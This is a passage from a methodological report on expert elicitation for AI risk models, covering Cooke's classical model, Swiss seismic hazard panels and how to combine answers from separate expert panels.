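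Some of this work turned out to matter little. The analysts of the European code considered 376 inputs in separate parts of the calculation, then kept the 186 most relevant for the overall analysis because the computers of the time couldn't handle them all. They kept only 35 of the 162 food-chain inputs, although the two food panels had answered 324 questions. The organisers had chosen the questions using earlier sensitivity studies, so even sensible screening can leave experts with work that hardly affects the result. AI risk modellers, who have fewer experts, could first run the model with wide provisional ranges before asking experts to refine them.

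For the final results, the organisers gave every expert equal weight, mainly to preserve different ways of modelling the same process. They also tried performance weights for the dispersion and deposition panels, and Goossens and Cooke report that these gave narrower ranges. Narrower ranges are an improvement only if they still contain the true value often enough.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the classical model, a method for checking this. For each quantity, an expert gives three values. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These 5%, 50% and 95% points divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, 5% of the true answers to the seed questions should fall into the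 lowest interval, 45% into each of the two middle ones and 5% into the highest.

The calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits this pattern. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the calculation. Let p₁ to p₄ be the expected shares and s₁ to s₄ the actual shares. The relative information between them is

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

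which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they diverge. If the expert is accurate and the N seed questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value of this test, or the chance that an accurate expert would do at least this badly through bad luck:

calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

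Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions. For Ana, the true answers fall into the four intervals 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, exactly as expected, so her score is 1. For Ben, they fall 2, 8, 7 and 3 times, which gives a score of 0.27. For Carla, they fall 6, 4, 4 and 6 times:

I(s, p) = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751

2N × I(s, p) = 40 × 0.751 = 30.0

Carla's score is about 0.0000014, or one in 700,000. She may still know the subject well, and her middle values are too high exactly as often as too low. But 12 of the 20 answers fall outside her ranges, when only two should have, so she is far too sure of herself.

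Someone who gives very wide ranges gets off more lightly. If none of the 20 answers falls outside an expert's ranges, and they divide evenly around the middle values, the score is still 0.24. The classical model therefore also has an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes an overall range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that overall range that the expert's four intervals take up, the score for one question is

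information score = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

and the expert's overall information score is the average across the seed questions. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst measures the shares on a logarithmic scale.

If the quantity is a percentage and the overall range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 divides the range into intervals covering 5%, 10%, 10% and 75% of it, and gets an information score of 1.22. An expert who answers 5, 25 and 45 has a 90% range twice as wide and scores half as much, 0.61.

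The weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off. Anyone below the cut-off gets no weight. The analyst then scales the weights so that they add up to one. With a cut-off of 0.05, and with Ben and Carla giving ranges half as wide as Ana's, the results are:

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
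| Ana | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 65% |
| Ben | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.22 | 35% |
| Carla | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.0000014 | 1.22 | 0% |

Ben's precision makes up for some of his poorer calibration, but Carla's can't make up for hers, and her weight would be about two in a million even without a cut-off. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that the cut-off is there so that experts can expect the highest score in the long run only by stating what they really believe. Analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score on the seed questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

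With ten seeds, the highest possible calibration score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer in some intervals. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, two experts give the same 90% ranges, but one of them also gets four middle values exactly right. The method counts those answers as falling below the middle, and that expert's score drops from 0.83 to 0.39. Because of these effects, the test can identify badly overconfident people but can't rank good experts finely, and Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores above about 0.05.

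The weights apply to the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their 5%, 50% and 95% points is easier but can give absurd results. If one expert answers 5, 15 and 25 and another answers 40, 50 and 60, the averages are 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5. That implies a 90% chance that the truth lies between 22.5 and 42.5, a range both experts consider unlikely. Averaging their distributions gives that range a chance of about 13%. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that combinations that averaged the points failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

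### Do the weights improve the estimates?

Most experts do poorly on seed questions. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) examines 49 studies conducted since 2006. Only 133 of the 516 experts, about a quarter, would pass the calibration test at the 5% level. Reputation doesn't help much in finding the experts who would pass. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) cites research in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publications but not performance.

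The same review describes a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006, for which official figures came out later. The target questions concerned the same quantities in 2025, and in a world where ships had never brought in foreign species. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Only two experts received weight, and their combined estimate scored 0.93, against 0.04 for equal weights. The two methods gave similar medians, but the ranges from equal weights were on average about a third wider.

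This comparison favors performance weights because it uses the same seeds to set the weights and to test them. A fairer, out-of-sample test uses questions that played no part in setting the weights. The true answers to target questions rarely become known, so researchers hold back some of the seeds instead. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, left out one seed at a time, set the weights from the rest and tested them on the omitted seed. The performance score dropped considerably, and performance weights no longer clearly beat equal weights. Lin and Cheng questioned whether seed questions were worth the extra effort.

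Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one seed at a time biases the test. They imagine two experts predicting coin tosses, one of whom gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their combined estimate is 50%. If an analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined estimate gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out one of the heads has the opposite effect. In this example, the test always moves weight towards the expert who gave the missing result the lower probability.

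Colson and Cooke instead set the weights from 80% of the seeds and tested them on the other 20%, averaging the results over every way of dividing the seeds. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose the two for testing. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 post-2006 studies they examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would occur about once in 1,000 times.

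But the advantage shrank out of sample, as Lin and Cheng had found. When Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, the performance-weighted estimates scored 3.4 times as high as the equally weighted ones on average. Out of sample, they scored 1.4 times as high. There they were less well calibrated than the equally weighted estimates, but scored higher because they were about twice as informative. The results of most models of catastrophic AI risk depend on unlikely extremes, so it isn't obvious that narrower ranges are worth a loss of calibration in these models.

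Later work has strengthened the case that experts really differ. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights did better out of sample in 42 of 49 studies. To test whether the differences between experts were just luck, they shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts. If only luck separated the real experts, a panel's average calibration would exceed that of 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. In a 2022 update covering 58 studies, Cooke estimated that luck could still explain the differences in a fifth to a quarter of them.

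Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test supports the method but not any specific set of weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight for at least one choice of seeds. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which 13 seeds the analysts used.

Cooke devised the classical model and co-wrote most of the favourable tests, so work by other groups is valuable. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the method to predictions that 58 people had made about the Great Barrier Reef. They conclude that performance weights can improve on equal weights but are not guaranteed to, and that decision makers must judge whether the effort is worthwhile.

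### Scoring several panels

In a model divided among panels, each panel needs seeds from its own field. In their 2018 review, Colson and Cooke warn against general knowledge questions, because experts do no better on them than other people and their scores don't predict how well they will do in their own subject. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds for a workshop with up to 35 target questions, so eight such panels would need at least 120. The joint study's organisers had outside help finding their seeds, for which Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, thank radiation and energy institutes in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands.

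Seed questions must meet a stricter standard than target questions because analysts need the actual answers to score a panel. A question about how many cancers would occur among 100 million people who had each received one gray is clear because someone could in principle count them, but nobody will ever run that experiment. To score a panel on late health effects, an analyst would need something that researchers are about to measure, such as the next update on cancer among atomic bomb survivors.

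A mixed panel makes scoring harder. A malware analyst who is well calibrated on cyberattacks may be badly overconfident about viruses, so one overall weight would be wrong for both subjects. Separate weights for each field would solve this, but they don't fit SaferAI's method of taking all the values in a simulation run from one expert, because that expert would have a different weight at each node.

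Analysts can compare calibration scores between panels only after adjusting for the number of seeds. Carla's pattern of answers gives a score of about one in 700,000 with 20 seeds, but the same proportions with ten seeds would give about one in 500. To adjust for this, analysts use the smaller number of seeds in the formula for both panels. Information scores can't be compared between panels, because each depends on the overall range, which depends on what the other members of the panel said. The final weights are products of the two scores, so they aren't comparable either.

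The risk model doesn't need such comparisons, because each panel's weights affect only its own nodes. But this also means a weak panel has as much influence over its nodes as a strong one. In a Spanish study of future antibiotic resistance, the combined estimate had a calibration score of about 0.00001 with equal weights and 0.00004 with performance weights. The panel was overconfident as a whole, so reweighting its members couldn't correct the estimate. An analyst with scores like these should widen the panel's ranges or recruit different people, and should tell readers which nodes rely on a panel that failed the calibration test.

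### Seed questions for AI risk models

Many nodes in AI risk models are probabilities of single events, but analysts have used the classical model almost entirely for continuous quantities such as speeds and doses. Often the analyst can turn the probability into a frequency. For example, the analyst can ask how many of 100 similar beginners would succeed in the laboratory, rather than how likely one beginner is to succeed. That number is measurable, and an expert can give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for it.

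This doesn't work for a decision that a particular government will make once, and scoring small probabilities takes many questions. If an expert gives 20 independent events a 10% chance each and none of them happens, the estimates may still be right, since correct estimates would produce that result 12% of the time. If the expert gives each event a 1% chance, it would take about 300 events, none of which happened, to count against the estimates at the 5% level.

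The best seeds, according to Hanea and Nane, are predictions about the same subject as the target questions. For AI risk models, these are some of the possibilities:

| Seed questions | Who would answer | What they would test | What they would not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates for separate tasks in an uplift trial that hasn't reported yet | Virologists and people who teach laboratory skills | Judgement of what beginners can do with a given kind of help | How long attackers persist, or how much future AI systems will help |
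| Unreleased benchmark results for new AI systems | AI evaluators | Knowledge of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving | Whether a high score means useful help, or what AI will do in five years |
| Days between the publication of a software flaw and the first known attack on it | Exploit developers and threat analysts | Judgement of how fast attackers work | Use of flaws that nobody has published |
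| Numbers of reported attacks, arrests and convictions in the next six months | Threat analysts and terrorism scholars | Knowledge of common kinds of attack and how often they come to light | Secret plans, or decisions about attacks without precedent |

Uplift trials are the closest seeds to a node in the model, but forecasts about a single trial, such as Active Site's, are closely linked. The calibration formula treats every seed as independent, so one mistaken belief about beginners would lower an expert's score many times over. If Carla's 20 seeds were four groups of five that tended to go wrong together, they would count as closer to four independent questions. Using four in the formula would raise her score from one in 700,000 to about one in nine, which would not justify excluding her.

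Benchmark results are more plentiful and arrive within weeks, but they have a similar weakness, because one unexpectedly good AI system can beat the forecasts on many tests at once. An analyst should spread the questions over several developers, release dates and kinds of task. Including the scores of human experts would also help, as forecasters can misjudge those too. Panel members who work for an AI company should skip questions about its results, which they may already have seen.

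Seeds about intent are scarcer, but the studies that Cooke and colleagues list include panels on terrorism, political violence and geopolitics. In Cooke's 2022 figures, performance weights did better than equal weights for terrorism and geopolitics. For political violence, with 16 experts and 21 seeds, they scored only about half as well as equal weights, even on the seeds that had set the weights. These results don't settle whether anyone can forecast intent reliably, and Colson and Cooke's 2018 review cites a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on behaviour. Seeds of this kind could still expose experts on intent who are badly overconfident.

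Some panels in an AI risk model will therefore have good seeds and others will have none. Equal weights tend to give wider ranges than performance weights. If the analyst uses equal weights only for the panels without seeds, those panels' nodes would seem to contribute more to the uncertainty, partly because of how the analyst combined their answers. Funders might then conclude that intent needs more research than laboratory skill, even though the two panels were equally unsure. To check for this, the analyst can calculate the risk twice, once with equal weights everywhere and once with performance weights wherever good seeds exist, and see whether the same nodes contribute most to the uncertainty.

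## Earthquake hazard studies: when panels define the same quantity differently

In the European–American study, the organisers fixed the units for each question before the panels answered. Earthquake panels instead build whole models, and each field measures an earthquake's size, its distance and the ground it shakes in its own way, so two panels can use the same word for different things.

Between 2000 and 2004, a project called PEGASOS estimated the earthquake hazard at Switzerland's four nuclear power stations. The PEGASOS Refinement Project revised the estimates between 2008 and 2013. The stations' operators paid for both projects. The Swiss nuclear regulator, now called ENSI, had asked for the first and reviewed both.

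### From an earthquake to the ground under a reactor

The calculation needs three kinds of judgement. Source experts estimate where earthquakes occur, how often they occur and how large they are. Shaking experts estimate how strongly hard rock shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. Soil experts estimate how the softer layers above the rock change the shaking. PEGASOS had twelve source experts in four teams of three, plus five shaking experts and four soil experts, according to the NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies*.

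For each kind of earthquake, the analysts multiply its yearly rate by the probability that it shakes the rock harder than some level, then add up the results. Here is a small example with invented numbers, for shaking above 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity:

| Magnitude of nearby earthquake | Yearly rate | Chance that the rock shakes harder than 0.3 g | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
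| About 5 | 0.002 | 1% | 0.00002 |
| About 6 | 0.0002 | 20% | 0.00004 |
| About 7 | 0.00002 | 50% | 0.00001 |
| Total | | | 0.00007 |

The rock would shake harder than 0.3 g about once in 14,000 years. If the soil amplifies shaking by 50%, the surface shakes harder than 0.45 g equally often. The Swiss analysts repeated the calculation for many levels of shaking, up to those expected once in ten million years. They also ran it for many combinations of the experts' alternative models to show how uncertain the answer was.

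### One earthquake, two magnitudes

Seismologists measure earthquake magnitude on several scales. Local magnitude is based on the size of the waves that nearby instruments record, while moment magnitude measures the size of the fault movement. For many Swiss earthquakes, the moment magnitude is about 0.2 lower than the local magnitude. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) lists the consistency of these scales among the main questions that the experts on earthquake sources and ground shaking had to settle.

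A difference of 0.2 sounds harmless. But earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so the change in the assumed rate is:

10^0.2 ≈ 1.6

Suppose the source experts count earthquakes by local magnitude, and the shaking experts' equations use moment magnitude. An earthquake that the source experts call a 6 is a 5.8 in the equations. Neither panel has made a mistake within its own field, but if nobody converts the magnitudes, the model contains about 1.6 times as many earthquakes of every size as it should, and the total in the table rises from 0.00007 to 0.00011.

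The Swiss experts did convert their magnitudes, but the first conversion was slightly wrong. Renault and colleagues report that a new earthquake catalogue removed a bias of about 0.1 units for earthquakes above magnitude 3. By the same arithmetic, the old catalogue overstated the rates by about a quarter. The correction was the main reason the revised source models gave a somewhat lower hazard.

### Ten kilometres from what?

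Distance is just as ambiguous. A fault might break directly beneath a power station, starting 10 kilometres down and spreading up to a depth of 5 kilometres. The station would then be 10 kilometres from where the break started, 5 kilometres from the nearest part of the break, and zero kilometres from the area of ground directly above the break. Published shaking equations differ in which of these distances they use.

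PEGASOS converted every equation to one common distance measure. The NRC explains that such conversions add uncertainty, because one distance doesn't determine another exactly. In the refinement project, each equation kept its own measure, and the software calculated the appropriate distance for each simulated earthquake. This works only if the source experts give the position and shape of the break rather than a single distance. An interface variable should carry enough detail for the next panel to calculate whatever measure it needs.

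The experts found other mismatches at a workshop in December 2008:

| Quantity | Source experts | Shaking experts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of fault | Classified by how steeply the fault slopes | Classified by the direction in which the rock slips | Compared the slopes of recorded earthquakes in each slip category, and found the two systems consistent |
| Greatest distance | 500 km | 250 km in PEGASOS | Planned to extend the shaking models to 500 km |
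| Smallest magnitude | 4.5 posed no difficulty | Equations might not hold below 5 | Planned to adjust them using Swiss records |
| Largest magnitude | Up to 8 | Equations might not hold at 8 | Planned to check how they behaved there |

Not all of these mismatches mattered. Earthquakes more than 250 kilometres away hardly affect the hazard, so the gap between 250 and 500 kilometres mattered less than it seemed to. An analyst with little time can run the model under both definitions of each quantity and start with the mismatches that change the result most.

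### Where the rock ends

The shaking experts' estimates end at hard rock and the soil experts' estimates begin there, so both groups need to define hard rock the same way. Engineers describe it by the speed of shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Shaking grows as waves pass from stiff rock, where they travel fast, into material where they travel more slowly.

Suppose the shaking experts assume rock in which seismic waves travel at 2,000 metres per second, but the soil experts begin their calculation in rock where the waves travel at 1,100. Nobody has then modelled how the shaking changes between the two. By a simple rule that ignores differences in density and damping, the missing amplification is a factor of √(2,000 ÷ 1,100), or about 1.35, so the estimated shaking would be about a quarter too low.

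PEGASOS used a generic rock with a speed of 2,000 metres per second for every station. The refinement project defined the boundary separately for each station, with speeds ranging from 1,100 at Mühleberg to 2,500 at Gösgen. The separate definitions fitted the ground better, but they meant that nobody could directly compare the rock results between stations or with the earlier study.

At Gösgen, the soil experts weren't sure where the hard rock began. Some of their models put it 28 metres down, and others put it 560 metres down, beneath a thick layer of weathered rock. The shaking experts' estimates already allowed for the energy that waves lose in that layer. If the soil experts had allowed for it too, the model would have subtracted the loss twice, so the project told the soil analysts to set it to zero in the deep layer.

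One overlap remained because the layer also amplifies shaking, and the calculation counted that amplification twice for the deeper models. Renault and colleagues describe the result as slightly conservative. That seems a reasonable compromise, because the error is small, overstates the hazard and is disclosed in the report.

### The same variation, counted twice

Panels can agree on every definition and still count one source of uncertainty twice. Experts on shaking fit their equations to recordings from many sites. Two sites at the same distance from an earthquake can shake differently because the ground beneath them differs, so the scatter in the recordings includes variation between sites. Soil experts then study the ground at one power station and add their own uncertainty about how it responds. If the experts on shaking have left the variation between sites in their figures, the model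 includes it twice.

Suppose the scatter has three independent parts: 0.35 for differences between earthquakes, 0.45 for differences between repeated shakings of the same site, and 0.40 for differences between sites. These are illustrative standard deviations of the natural logarithm of the shaking. Independent spreads combine through their squares:

counted once: √(0.35² + 0.45² + 0.40²) ≈ 0.70

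last part counted twice: √(0.35² + 0.45² + 0.40² + 0.40²) ≈ 0.80

Even this seemingly small increase matters to nuclear engineers, because they care about rare, extreme shaking, and double counting distorts those probabilities the most. If the median shaking from some earthquake is 0.1 g, the chance of exceeding 0.5 g rises from about 1% to 2.2%, and the chance of exceeding 1 g rises from about 0.05% to 0.2%, a factor of four.

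The NRC's remedy is to choose one panel to remove the variation between sites, so that it is removed only once. In the refinement project, the shaking experts removed it by using the scatter among recordings from the same station, which in the example is √(0.35² + 0.45²), or 0.57. Three of the four experts chose average values near 0.6. The soil experts then supplied the uncertainty about each station's ground. They added random variation only for very strong shaking, which the recordings mostly don't cover.

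Even if the model counts an uncertainty only once, that uncertainty should belong to the panel that can reduce it. Suppose engineers drill boreholes and reduce the uncertainty about a station's ground from 0.40 to 0.20. If the soil experts are responsible for it, the total spread falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the chance of exceeding 0.5 g falls to about 0.4%. If the shaking experts had kept the worldwide 0.40, the boreholes would not have changed either figure.

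The opposite mistake is to leave the variation out. PEGASOS produced much higher hazard estimates than earlier Swiss studies had. Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, attribute the difference mainly to the older studies not properly accounting for random variation in shaking. When they added this variation to the old calculations, the results became comparable. Both mistakes are also possible when modeling safeguards against bioterrorism.

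### A procedure for reaching a joint model

Both Swiss projects followed a procedure that American regulators and industry had commissioned after two large studies of earthquake hazard reached significantly different results. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee concluded that such differences commonly come from how analysts run a study rather than from the science. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, set out its procedure, which has four levels:

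| Level | Who makes the judgements | How they test them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One analyst or a small team | They review the data and published models, and outside experts review their work |
| 2 | One analyst or a small team | They also question the people who produced the data and models |
| 3 | A larger team covering all the relevant fields | They hold at least three formal workshops, and a review panel follows the whole project |
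| 4 | Several experts or teams, each of which builds a complete model of its part | They do the same as at level 3, and a facilitator combines the models |

The NRC considers the step from level 2 to level 3 the largest in cost and complexity. Both Swiss projects were at level 4.

The procedure separates roles that experts usually mix. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator weighs all the credible models, including any of their own. An integrator turns the evaluations into a set of models and weights that covers the range of defensible views. At level 3, one team both evaluates and integrates. At level 4, each evaluator builds a full range, and the facilitator combines the ranges, normally with equal weights. Keeping these roles separate is demanding. For example, Kenneth Campbell, one of the Swiss shaking experts, had to judge a list of candidate models after co-writing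 one of them.

The workshops follow the same order. At the first, participants identify the important questions and the available data. At the second, proponents defend rival models and the evaluators question them. At the third, the evaluators see how their draft models affect the calculated hazard. The experts compare whole models and must justify leaving one out, whereas experts in a Delphi study mainly compare answers.

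Panels need joint meetings devoted to the boundaries between them. PEGASOS ran its three groups in parallel, and the regulator's reviewers later listed the boundaries as one of the unresolved issues. The refinement project therefore held joint workshops on them from its first months. A change in one panel's estimates can also reopen a boundary. In 2012 the shaking experts revised their estimates of energy loss in rock, so the analysts had to repeat soil calculations they had already finished. The soil experts then judged that the change made no significant difference.

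Reviewers follow the work from the start, because a reviewer who first reads a finished report may find a double count when it is too late to repeat the calculations. The regulator's four reviewers attended the refinement project's workshops as observers and commented in writing afterwards.

### What it cost, and what critics say

The refinement project took five years and involved 25 key experts from Europe and the United States. The procedure requires only three workshops, but the soil experts alone held nine, in addition to the joint ones. The main report has more than 3,000 pages, and the experts and their support staff also wrote 435 technical notes. ENSI (2015) notes in its final review that some of the delay came from original research rather than from the procedure.

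In return, the results became less uncertain. For rapid shaking, the 90% range for estimated surface shaking narrowed from a factor of about six to a factor of about three. Much of this came from better shaking equations, so the narrowing doesn't measure what the boundary workshops achieved. But new soil measurements contradicted one another, and the soil experts' uncertainty grew.

The procedure didn't guarantee that anyone would accept the results. The sharp rise in the PEGASOS estimates surprised the operators, who had taken no active part in the technical discussions. People on the operators' side published papers attacking the results and the method, and the experts published replies. In 2005 the operators proposed cutting the estimated shaking by 20%, and the regulator allowed this temporarily. Renault and colleagues blame the dispute on the operators' lack of involvement. But operators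 have a financial interest in a low estimate, so there is also a case for keeping them at a distance. In *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* (2016), Klügel, of the Gösgen plant, describes the scientists as completely independent of their sponsors. The refinement project kept the operators better informed and left the judgements to the experts.

Continuous review didn't prevent a late rejection. ENSI praised the refinement project's work on shaking and soil but called its source models "deficient and not acceptable". The project had concentrated on shaking and soil because earlier calculations had shown that the source models contributed least to the uncertainty. A part that contributes little uncertainty can still fail a regulator's review. ENSI later issued hazard figures from a hybrid model and set deadlines for new safety analyses.

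More fundamentally, it is hard to check the NRC's expectation that any suitable group of experts who follow the procedure will reach the same range of estimates. In the refinement project, the shaking experts' average estimates differed by a factor of only about 1.2, while the alternatives within their models spanned a factor of about three. Renault and colleagues take this as a sign that each expert considered the whole field's views. But the same pattern would appear if months of discussion had drawn the experts together, an effect NUREG-1150 tried to avoid by keeping its experts from sharing their numbers. Asking two separate groups to study the same site would be a better test, and a comparison of that kind prompted the procedure.

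The National Academies noted that the committee wrote much more about eliciting and combining opinions than about calculating the hazard. Good discussion alone won't reveal a double count, so someone also has to trace each quantity through the calculation. This gets harder as models grow. With three or four options for each part, a model can have tens of thousands of combinations, and the NRC warns that errors become more likely and harder to spot.

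The USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* records the practical improvements that about 40 practitioners recommended at a 2009 meeting. Under the NRC's later guidance, sponsors can save work by paying for one thorough regional study at level 3 or 4, which analysts can then adapt to each site at level 2. AI risk modellers could likewise share one thorough study of how beginners learn laboratory work.

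### "Novice", "access" and "uplift"

AI risk models have problems similar to the magnitude problem. A machine learning panel and a biology panel may both talk about novices who get uplift from access to an AI system, but mean different things by "novice", "uplift" and "access".

An AI evaluator may use "novice" to mean a science graduate who has never worked in a virology laboratory, while a virologist may use it to mean someone who has never held a pipette. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, science graduates without AI are ten times as likely to succeed in the laboratory as other people with enough money. Confusing the two groups could therefore make the result wrong by a factor of ten, a far larger error than a mismatch of 0.2 in earthquake magnitude would cause.

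"Access" might mean an afternoon with a public chatbot that refuses dangerous requests, but in Active Site's trial it meant eight weeks with several leading models whose safety filters were off. A capability estimate for one kind of access provides little information about capability under the other.

"Uplift" is ambiguous even when both panels look at the same result. Suppose a trial finds that 20% of participants complete a task without AI and 40% with it. The biologists want to apply this to a harder task, which 2% of people complete without AI:

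| How the panel reads the trial's result | Success at the harder task with AI |
|---|---|
| The success rate doubles | 4% |
| The odds of success rise by a factor of 2.67 | 5.2% |
| The success rate rises by 20 percentage points | 22% |

The highest answer is more than five times the lowest. The trial can't show which reading is right for the harder task, so the panels need to discuss it. If the AI evaluators report only "an uplift of two" or "an uplift of 20", the biologists may not realise there is more than one reading.

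The panels can also count the same variation twice. Some people get much more out of an AI system than others, so the range that AI evaluators give for a random novice includes differences in skill. If the biologists also widen their range because attackers differ in skill, the model includes those differences twice. The Swiss solution works here too, with the AI evaluators estimating results for people of a stated skill and the biologists or terrorism researchers estimating how skill varies among attackers.

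### Specifying an interface variable

A written specification can settle these questions before anyone gives a number. The example below replaces "usable help" with the share of people who end up with a workable plan for a harmless laboratory task. AI evaluators estimate this share, and virologists take it as given.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Science graduates with less than two weeks of laboratory practice, working alone |
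| Time | Eight weeks, for up to four hours a day |
| Resources | The internet, one named version of an AI system, and a fixed list of available materials |
| Safeguards assumed | The AI system answers every question, and a separate node covers refusals |
| Measure of success | Biologists who don't know who used AI judge that the person's final plan would work |
| Form of the answer | The percentage who succeed with AI and the percentage without it, each with a 90% range |
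| What the range covers | Uncertainty about the average for this population, but not differences between individuals |

The last two rows matter because a panel can follow all the others and still report a ratio when the next panel needs percentages, or include variation that another panel is meant to cover. If the panel reports both percentages, the virologists can calculate whichever kind of uplift they need, just as a full description of a fault lets analysts calculate the distance each shaking equation requires.

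A specification for graduates doesn't cover other attackers. If the risk model also includes trained biologists or the general public, the analyst needs a separate specification and matching estimates for each group. Otherwise, someone will eventually apply the graduates' figure to everyone, much as the Swiss shaking models would have had to be extended from 250 to 500 kilometres.

Two panels can agree on the wording of a definition and still understand it differently. The Swiss experts used real earthquakes to check their two systems for classifying faults. Similarly, an analyst can give both panels short descriptions of a dozen people, including a pharmacist, a hobby brewer and a biology student who left after a year, and ask which of them belong to the population. The analyst can also ask which of a dozen finished plans count as workable. If the panels sort the people or the plans differently,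 the definition needs rewriting before anyone estimates a probability.

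## Food security and nuclear emergencies: when separate panels can be combined

Even if two panels agree on every definition, multiplying their answers can give a wrong result when both answers depend on the same unknown, such as how capable AI systems will be next year. This can happen even if each answer is right.

The statisticians Jim Smith, Martine Barons and Manuele Leonelli worked out when a decision maker can safely combine separate panels' answers. Their theory grew out of two practical systems, one for nuclear emergencies in Europe and one for food security in Britain.

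### A nuclear emergency system that dropped the uncertainty

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, European governments took different, often conflicting measures, which confused the public. Several institutes then built RODOS (Real-time On-line Decision Support), a system meant to give every country the same predictions in an emergency. Separate groups of scientists wrote its modules, which predicted how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would take it, how much would reach people and their food, and how much harm it would do.

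Uncertainty had become a major design issue by 1990–91, according to *The design of methodologies for a nuclear emergency management system*, a case study from the REF, Britain's assessment of university research. Smith, Faria and colleagues stressed in *Probabilistic data assimilation within RODOS* that every module had to represent its uncertainty in a compatible form. But some modules produced probabilities and others only a single forecast, and the full calculations needed too much computing power. In practice, each module passed only a list of averages to the next. Smith, Barons and Leonelli recall in *Decision Focused Inference on Networked Probabilistic Systems* that decision makers had to allow for the uncertainty themselves, using rules of thumb.

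Averages can mislead even when they are correct. Suppose a plume is equally likely to miss a town or to give everyone there a dose of 20 units, and that harm grows with the square of the dose. A health module that receives only the average dose, 10, calculates a harm of 100. The expected harm is really half of 400, or 200. In general,

average of the squared dose = (average dose)² + variance of the dose

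so this health module needs the variance as well as the average, though nothing more. What a panel must pass on depends on what the next calculation does with it.

*Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* includes sample RODOS output that compares relocating 160,000 people with relocating 706,000. The larger relocation would prevent an estimated 3,200 fatal cancers instead of 1,700, and would cost 11 billion roubles more. Without a range around the additional 1,500 cancers prevented, a minister couldn't tell whether the extra benefit was nearly certain or might be close to zero.

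### Several panels, one oil price

The food security project began with Warwickshire County Council, which wanted to know how cuts in government funding would affect local people's access to food. Forecasting this takes experts on crops, supply chains, household income and nutrition. Several of their subjects depend on the price of oil, which affects the cost of growing and transporting food and the money families have left to buy it. The weather also affects the subjects of more than one panel.

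If the crop panel expects expensive oil and the income panel expects cheap oil, the combined forecast describes a situation neither panel expects. Having both panels assume the same average oil price is better but doesn't solve the problem, because expensive oil raises food prices and leaves families with less to spend in the same year.

One large model could keep these links consistent, but experts in each field keep revising their part, so it would soon be out of date. Smith and his co-authors therefore asked when an imaginary decision maker could adopt every panel's beliefs about its own subject and still be coherent, meaning that the resulting probabilities don't contradict one another. Ideally, this person would reach the same conclusions as someone who had studied all the panels' evidence directly.

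### What the panels must agree on first

The panels need a structural consensus, meaning they agree on what variables belong in the model and which variables affect which others. If the model will compare policies, the panels must also agree on the list of policies and how to score the outcomes.

*A decision support system for addressing food security in the United Kingdom* (Barons, Fonseca and colleagues, 2021) describes how the food project reached its consensus. Over several workshops, the police and staff from council departments such as public health, education and emergency planning said what they thought caused food insecurity. The researchers turned these beliefs into a diagram, and the participants corrected it. If people strongly disagreed about whether a link existed, the researchers included it at first, unless everyone thought its effect was weak. This is a sensible rule for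 AI models too, because an analyst can only test whether a link matters if the model includes it.

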